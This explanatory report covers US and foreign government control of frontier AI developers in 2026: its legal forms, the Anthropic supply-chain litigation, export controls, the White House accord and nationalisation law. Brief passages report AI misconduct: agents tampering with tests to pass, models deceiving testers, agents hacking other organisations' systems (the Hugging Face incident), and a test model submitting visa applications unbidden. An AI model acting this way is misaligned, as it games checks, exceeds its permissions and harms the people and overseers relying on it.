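# Government control of frontier AI development and the role of safety staff within it

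## What does it mean for a government to control frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build most of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States, and China's developers are also mostly private. Governments are increasingly involved in what these companies build and release, partly because the systems have military and intelligence value and partly because they may be dangerous. Some people now want governments to run the development themselves.

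"Control" can mean several things, and the word "nationalisation" tends to obscure the differences. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published after the White House's AI order of June 2026, distinguishes between who has custody of a system, who gets access to it, who decides on its release and who has final authority. The answers can differ between stages of a model's life.

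### From training run to release

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can therefore intervene before training begins, through export controls on chips, permits for power and buildings, or a duty to report large computing clusters.

Training has two broad parts. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, code and images, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it predicts the material better. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools) by showing it good answers, scoring its attempts and rewarding the ones that succeed. A state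 could require developers to ask permission for training runs above a certain size, put its own people on site, or order a halt. Without such powers, it mostly relies on companies to disclose their runs voluntarily.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and much of this work happens in post-training. Alignment is hard because training rewards whatever scores well, and a system can score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some writers use the term more loosely. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a libertarian critique from October 2026, applies it to the incident that led to the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident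 only partly fits the strict definition, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents responsible once it had found them.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators might ask it to find security holes in software, or check whether it deceives users when it would benefit from doing so. Test scores alone do not establish whether a system is safe enough to use. To establish that, engineers in fields such as nuclear power write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence at each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for an AI model might argue that the model cannot do a certain kind of damage, that monitoring would catch the attempt if it could, and that the damage would stay small if monitoring failed. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the weakest step. A government deciding whether to approve a model needs some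 argument of this kind.

Internal deployment is the use of a model, before release, inside the organisation that built it. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. A state whose powers apply only once a model is publicly released can miss this stage altogether. A model can do consequential work while the public has no access to it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected companies and organisations, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

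A company can release a model by giving a few partners access, selling access through its own servers, or publishing the weights. In the first two cases, the company can later cut users off. Nobody can recall published weights, so the state's last good chance to intervene with an open model comes before publication.

### Forms of control

The weakest form of control is requiring developers to give the government information. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Testing before release is a stronger form, because government staff handle the model themselves. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day channel for this testing. It rejected licensing, under which a developer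 would need the government's permission to train or release a model.

A government has contract leverage when it buys AI. It can set terms of use, ask for special versions for classified networks, and threaten to switch suppliers. The supplier also has leverage as long as it is hard to replace. Anthropic sold AI to the US military but excluded its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These exclusions led to an open conflict with the Pentagon in early 2026.

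A government that takes an equity stake in a company becomes a shareholder. In a public-private consortium, companies pool researchers and computers in a joint venture with the government as a partner. A state project is a single programme to build frontier AI that a government runs or directs, though its scientists may still work for private contractors. Nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to state ownership.

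| Form of control | Who owns the company | Who directs the research | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information duties | Private investors | The company | The company |
| Testing before release | Private investors | The company | The company, unless another law lets the state act on the results |
| Licensing | Private investors | The company, within the licence's conditions | The company or the licensing body |
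| Contract leverage | Private investors | The company, with an eye to its largest customer | The company; the state can only stop buying |
| Equity stake | Investors and the state | The company's management | Depends on the rights attached to the shares |
| Public-private consortium | Investors keep their companies; the partners share the venture | A joint board | Whoever the founding agreement names |
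| State project | The state, or private contractors | A government programme head | The government |
| Nationalisation | The state | Managers whom the state appoints | The government |

The order is rough, because being refused a licence constrains a company more than losing a contract, but contracts give the government more influence over what the company builds. The last column matters most for safety. Under licensing, either the company or the state can stop a model, whereas only the state can in a state project or a nationalised company. Whether removing the company's power to stop a model makes anyone safer depends on which of the two would have used that power, and on who inside the government can use it.

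Practice is messier than the table, and a government can restrict a model without owning anything. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, after Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials of a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to decide, and concluded that cloud providers may become regulators of a sort. The Cato Institute objects that the executive can keep a model off the market without a specific statute, published reasons or a route of appeal.

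### Owning a company and controlling it

US Steel is an example of government control without ownership. In 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel bought 100% of the company's shares for $14.9 billion, DW reported, but the US government kept a single preferred share, known as a "golden share". Under the agreement, US Steel's charter would list nearly a dozen actions the company cannot take without approval from the president or his designee, according to The Spokesman-Review. Nippon had argued that this influence should lapse after perhaps three or four years, but American officials insisted that it be permanent.

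Within months, US Steel planned to idle its Granite City plant in Illinois, and the White House says it blocked the plan by threatening to invoke the share (AM 590 The Answer, *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision*). In November 2025, Trump named a Commerce Department official to exercise the share's powers and a department lawyer to sit on the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

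Intel, the chipmaker, is the reverse case. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million of its shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. Intel described the holding as passive. The government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. President Trump announced that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", according to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*. Under the terms Intel published, he was roughly right about ownership but wrong about control. Those terms may still understate the government's influence. It was already supporting Intel financially, and the money for the shares came from grants and awards it had promised but not yet paid. Trump says he told the chief executive to hand over a tenth of the company, which, if true, means the government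 had leverage over Intel before it owned the shares.

The same distinction applies to proposals for AI companies. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two such proposals. Publicly held non-voting shares would pay citizens a portion of the profits, while golden shares would let governments veto decisions when public safety is at risk. Only golden shares are a form of control, and what they let a government control depends on how the veto is worded. At Granite City the government used its share to keep a plant running, but a safety veto would have to let the state halt a training run or a release that the owners want.

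China's government relies even less on formal ownership. It can pressure private developers through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels, so The Cairo Review prefers the term "state steering".

### Where the debate came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government takeover to a wide audience in June 2024. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. He argued that a start-up cannot protect its model weights against Chinese espionage and that nobody should leave a weapon of that power to a chief executive. He also argued that competing companies will find it hard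 to slow down for safety, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead", using part of its head start over rivals to solve problems first.

Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the companies might merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government. He did not insist on nationalisation in the strict sense, and presented all this mainly as a forecast. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

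By August 2024 a rival forecast had a name, "soft nationalisation". It predicts that the state will gain increasing control over private AI companies through law, contracts and pressure, without owning them. On this view, a government wants things such as secure model weights, military access and a way to deny the technology to rivals. It can get each through a separate measure, and will adopt more measures as its worries grow. Outright takeover is the last resort, because the companies are enormous and taking them over would cause a huge legal and political fight. One objection is that these obstacles look large only while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry. A government that feared superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might find ways around them. The two camps therefore disagree more about how alarmed governments will become, and how quickly, than about legal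 forms.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress took up the idea. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The specific steps it proposed were more modest than the program's name suggests. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would assign a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first. Neither step would give the government its own laboratory or a way to halt a private one.

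The argument has since spread well beyond specialists. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technology has prompted similar calls for state control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, replies from the left that oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. The Cairo Review regards formal nationalisation as an option for a crisis and soft nationalisation as already under way, with the companies coming to resemble defence contractors, privately owned but subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency.

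### The people whose job is safety

Safety staff are the people in or contracted to a government programme whose work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. Their jobs and what they get to see vary a good deal.

Evaluators in government institutes test models that other organizations have built. Their main employers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests them and also studies their safety. Evaluators can find and report dangerous abilities, but they usually get access to a model after the developer has made most of its choices. Under a voluntary scheme, they also depend on the developer for that access.

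Alignment researchers in a state project would work on the training itself. Most people with this skill now work for companies, and a takeover would make many of them government staff or contractors almost immediately. They would see the system most closely, but they would also work closest to the people who want it finished. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected the core researchers in the government project he described to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a secure facility and "reduced freedom to leave", and he did not exempt those who work on safety.

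Auditors and inspectors examine the organisation as well as the model. They check whether the security measures exist, whether the logs are complete and whether the developer did what it claimed in its safety case. They need a legal right to enter the premises and see records, which the weaker forms of control may not provide. Advisers to decision-makers may never work with a model directly. They turn other people's findings into advice for a minister, a general or a president, and are often the only safety staff present when that person decides.

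Aschenbrenner imagines a decision in which the alignment measurements on a new system look ambiguous and delaying the next training run by three months might clear them up, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Evaluators and alignment researchers would supply the measurements, auditors could say how far to trust them, and an adviser would have to explain to an official, probably within days, what a three-month delay might achieve.

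## How much control do governments have now?

Congress has passed no law that lets the US government halt the training of an AI model because it is dangerous. An official who wanted a three-month delay today would have to persuade the company, or stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use one such law, which covers military production, and used others that cover procurement and exports. It also made several voluntary arrangements with developers, although some are harder to refuse than "voluntary" implies.

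### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Under Title III the government can pay to expand production, and under Title VII it can demand information from industry. The Biden administration used the Title VII power to impose its 2023 reporting duty. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

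In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic if the company kept its limits on military use. He also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude models were essential to national security and the second that they endangered it. Hegseth went ahead with the supply-chain label, so the dispute did not produce a ruling on how much power the Act gives the government over an AI company.

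A court would probably start with the difference between supplying a product and changing it. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that Claude without its usual restrictions is a different product, and that the usage limits are among its regular terms. The government could answer that the software is the same and only the contract changes. That argument is weaker if the military wants Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

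The Act is also poorly suited to safety, because Congress designed it to get things made. An order under Title I could require a developer to put a military version of a model ahead of its other work. To prevent a training run, the government would have to do something like allocate the chips to somebody else, and it is unclear whether that would survive a legal challenge.

### The supply-chain-risk label

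Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed over terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

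Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal court in California struck down the designation under section 3252 and permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing it. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a review of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

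On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government on the second law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. The Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before excluding a supplier, but the judges treated this as harmless error. They also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term rather than because of its public advocacy. The California court had reached the opposite conclusion about his motives from the same record.

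The evidence about Claude itself was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They accepted that he could reasonably fear loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malicious intent, as the other law did.

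The ruling matters for safety because teaching a model to refuse some requests is an ordinary part of post-training. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government can now use a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against a domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has a new reason to offer a model with fewer restrictions. The Pentagon's worry has some basis, since some refusals would endanger soldiers, but the test the court applied doesn't distinguish those refusals from the ones a safety team would want to keep.

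The surviving designation covers only Pentagon contracts. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and the Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all dealings with the company. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. The company can still train models and sell them to other customers. The Cairo Review described the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, as reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks.

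### The order of 2 June

Trump nearly signed a different order in May. The draft included a request for 90 days of access to developers' advanced models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). He cancelled the signing event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to at most 30 days.

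The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models and to choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

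The label has no automatic consequence for the developer. It opens a voluntary procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. While a model is still in development, the company can ask the government whether it is likely to be covered.
2. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The company and the government together choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure that need time to fix their software.
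4. The company releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The period can also begin after the company's own staff have started using the model, because the order does not limit internal deployment.

The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive its testers, and still fall below the threshold. Amodei objected to this in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research as well as for cybersecurity. The benchmarks are also classified, so outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

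The order does not mention CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consultative role, through the commerce secretary. This is strange, though there is a case for putting the NSA in charge, because the agency has expertise in cyber operations and can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real weaknesses. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a danger to it and something it wants. A body with CAISI's remit would have less of a conflict of interest.

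Trump's order expressly rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release, and it contains no penalty for companies that stay out. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn their law firm's clients that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage for government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources and early access as a trusted partner. They expect the government to take significant interest in any company whose model might qualify.

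### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew the models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. These rules probably explain why Americans lost access to the models too. A public AI service has users in many countries and can't easily check the nationality of every user in the United States, so the safe way to comply is to switch it off. The law's reach is less settled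 for people who use a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights.

Export controls also appeal to officials because the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from most of the laws companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but those are harder to win. Anthropic's two court cases concerned the supply-chain labels, and neither decided whether the export controls were lawful.

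On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. It was reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The delay, which was legally voluntary, lasted at least 12 days.

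### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because the government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order required, but it declined to publish it. The think tank worries about favouritism. For example, officials could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. It does not claim that either has happened.

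The Cato Institute also objects to the missing rules but is more worried about speech. It warns that a president could call a model dangerous when his real objection was that it seemed "too woke", and that without published reasons the company would have little basis for a lawsuit. The institute may overstate the legal difficulty, since the California court did find retaliation in the supply-chain case. However, that case involved a long public quarrel and a record for a judge to examine, while an official who quietly asks a company to wait leaves much less evidence.

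The administration bases its answer on the text of the June order, which disclaims licensing, and on its general approach. At the end of September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was blunter, saying that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", and that it had many other tools, according to the Cato Institute.

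Strictly speaking, the administration is right that developers have no general duty to seek approval. The critics are describing what happens to a company that acts on that freedom. So far they can point to one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, both in June 2026, which is little evidence of a system. But the belief that the government might intervene again is enough to deter a company from defying a request, and Michael has told companies that it might.

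The two think tanks want different remedies. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The Cato Institute wants safeguards against the government itself. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of both complaints and let safety staff know what kind of finding could justify a restriction.

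### The accord of 29 September

After several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump chose a pledge instead of a rule. He signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On the same day, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change of name that does not affect anyone's powers.

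The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

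On paper, the accord covers more of a company's work than the June order, because it includes training and alignment as well as cyber abilities before release. But each company chooses its own auditor, so it could hire a lenient one and still keep its promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no shared method of testing.

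The government also cannot enforce any of the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Michael is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, who took over the government's personnel office that year.

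*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the force's work is divided. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

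The last of these subjects might correct the June order's narrow focus on cyber abilities, though a report doesn't oblige anyone to act. According to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The task force's leaders were much tougher in public, warning companies after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. They cited no law requiring notification. The threat presumably rests on the tools Michael has mentioned, and he comes from the department that excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. A company that reports bad news has to trust him not to use it against the company, which is a weakness in an early-warning system.

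On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment in critical areas. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the independent board committee.

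These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The milestones don't specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone will publish the findings or what happens if the findings are bad, and none of them requires a company to stop a training run.

### What is binding

| Instrument | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
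|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | 1950 statute | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February and chose another tool | Any company that receives an order under it |
| First supply-chain label | Section 3252 of Title 10 | A California court struck it down on 27 August | Nobody, while the injunction lasts |
| Second supply-chain label | FASCSA | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has challenged the ruling | The Pentagon and contractors who receive written direction |
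| Export controls | Export-control law | Commerce applied them to Fable and Mythos on 12 June; Michael says they could return | The developer of a controlled model |
| Early access to models | Order of 2 June | The framework is reportedly complete but unpublished | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily |
| Accord and its milestones | None | First deadlines fall on 31 December | Nobody, legally |
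| Incident reporting | The task force's charter | Michael is building the system | No legal duty on developers announced so far |

Some binding law is largely separate from these instruments. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to hand over documents. It is reportedly already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Among state laws, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

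The federal government's binding powers are mostly blunt: officials can exclude a supplier or force a model off the market, but they have no settled way to require a particular test, inspect a training run or order a company to fix a model. Voluntary arrangements cover the more useful, less drastic measures, but they depend on companies continuing to cooperate.

### Amodei's request for a power to stop

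Amodei, the head of one of the companies, now wants the government to have more power over it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Amodei wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, but he still considers a general stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

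Under the last principle, regulators could block a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds if the model's safeguards do not match its capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That would come close to a legally binding pause threshold, which is a finding, defined in advance, that obliges a developer to stop training or deployment. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed giving government the power to block or discourage the deployment of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. Extending that power to training is a large step, because it would let regulators act before internal deployment begins.

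Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use their latest models to train future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version. It has also postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and he says no safety incident prompted this. He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

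His motives are probably mixed. A company that slows down alone loses ground, whereas a law would slow its rivals too, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only two weeks earlier. Still, the delay does hurt Anthropic, and few companies ask for a regulator that could block their main product. Some people who share his worries think he asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy woefully inadequate, while noting that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum.

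Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Congress may be more receptive now that Democrats have won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI is growing. Members have already introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to address the problem. Federal law does not grant the power Amodei describes, and will not until Congress passes a bill like these.

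### China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

China's government has clear powers over AI services that reach the public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, the provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can inspect the service and make the provider explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. They can order corrections and suspend the service. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they mostly don't cover training and internal deployment. To control those, the state can use the informal pressure described earlier and a 2017 law that obliges organisations to support intelligence work. Chinese officials could probably stop a training run, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out why, or whether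 safety was a reason.

The United Kingdom can inspect frontier models but has little power to control their development. UK AISI tests models before release, and Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the one the June order creates in the United States. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no statutory power to demand a model, require a change or block a release. Ministers can block the takeover of an AI company on national security grounds, and the data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, but neither power lets Britain halt a training run because the model looks dangerous. The United Kingdom also has few frontier developers to regulate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

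The European Union has the most explicit legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations, with access to source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them. They cover only the European market, so an American developer whose model was kept out of Europe could go on training and using it at home. The Act also exempts AI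 systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

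## Could a government take over an AI company?

The US government could lawfully take over an AI company if Congress authorised it and the Treasury paid the owners. A president who tried it without Congress would probably lose in court. Even with authorisation, the price would be enormous, and the researchers who make the company valuable could resign. It would be much easier to take over a company that agrees to give up shares or is about to go bankrupt.

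### Seizure by presidential order

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. A president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to seize property, and the majority found that Truman had neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes.

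Courts today rely heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Lawyers defending the seizure of an AI company would argue that Congress has been silent. That position is slightly better than Truman's, but they would still have to identify the source of the president's power, and Truman's appeal to the Korean War failed.

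The Defense Production Act is the obvious legal basis for a takeover, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman has proposed using it to expropriate AI companies. But his earlier Forever Wars piece, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, accepts that the Youngstown ruling limits what a president can do with the Act. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A section of the 1948 Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, provided the government pays. Congress wrote that section for factories and mines. It might cover a data centre, but it is hard to see how it would cover a research team.

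A new statute would give the government the authority that Truman lacked. Congress has authorised state ownership several times, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. It set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 and Amtrak in 1970, and during the 2008–09 financial crisis it passed the rescue programme that the government used to take stakes in banks and General Motors. Under a 1945 law, a federal agency may acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if another law specifically allows it.

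### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and an ordinary statute cannot override that. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies, which he described as a one-time tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that calling it a tax makes no difference, because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue. Taking only half of the stock doesn't avoid the problem either, since the Supreme Court once found a taking when a New York building owner had to give up a small part of her roof for a cable box. The post comes from a libertarian law blog and opposes the whole idea, but scholars who disagree about most property questions agree that outright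 confiscation requires payment.

Compensation is normally market value, and courts measure what the owner lost rather than what the state gained. They also try to ignore price changes caused by the taking, so in principle a government can't threaten a company, wait for its shares to fall and pay the lower price. In practice, the owners would have to show how much of the fall the threat caused.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the lowest published valuation. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) put the company at about $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 (*Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, WGCU, 2026), which implies about $1.6 trillion on the same basis. The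 gap between the two closing valuations probably depends on whether they include shares that employees and lenders can claim later. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March funding round, so buying both companies would cost well over $2 trillion. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, so the government would have to separate it from Alphabet.

A buyer would also inherit Anthropic's obligations. A News reported that the company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. A state that wanted to slow AI development would therefore take on contracts for an enormous expansion.

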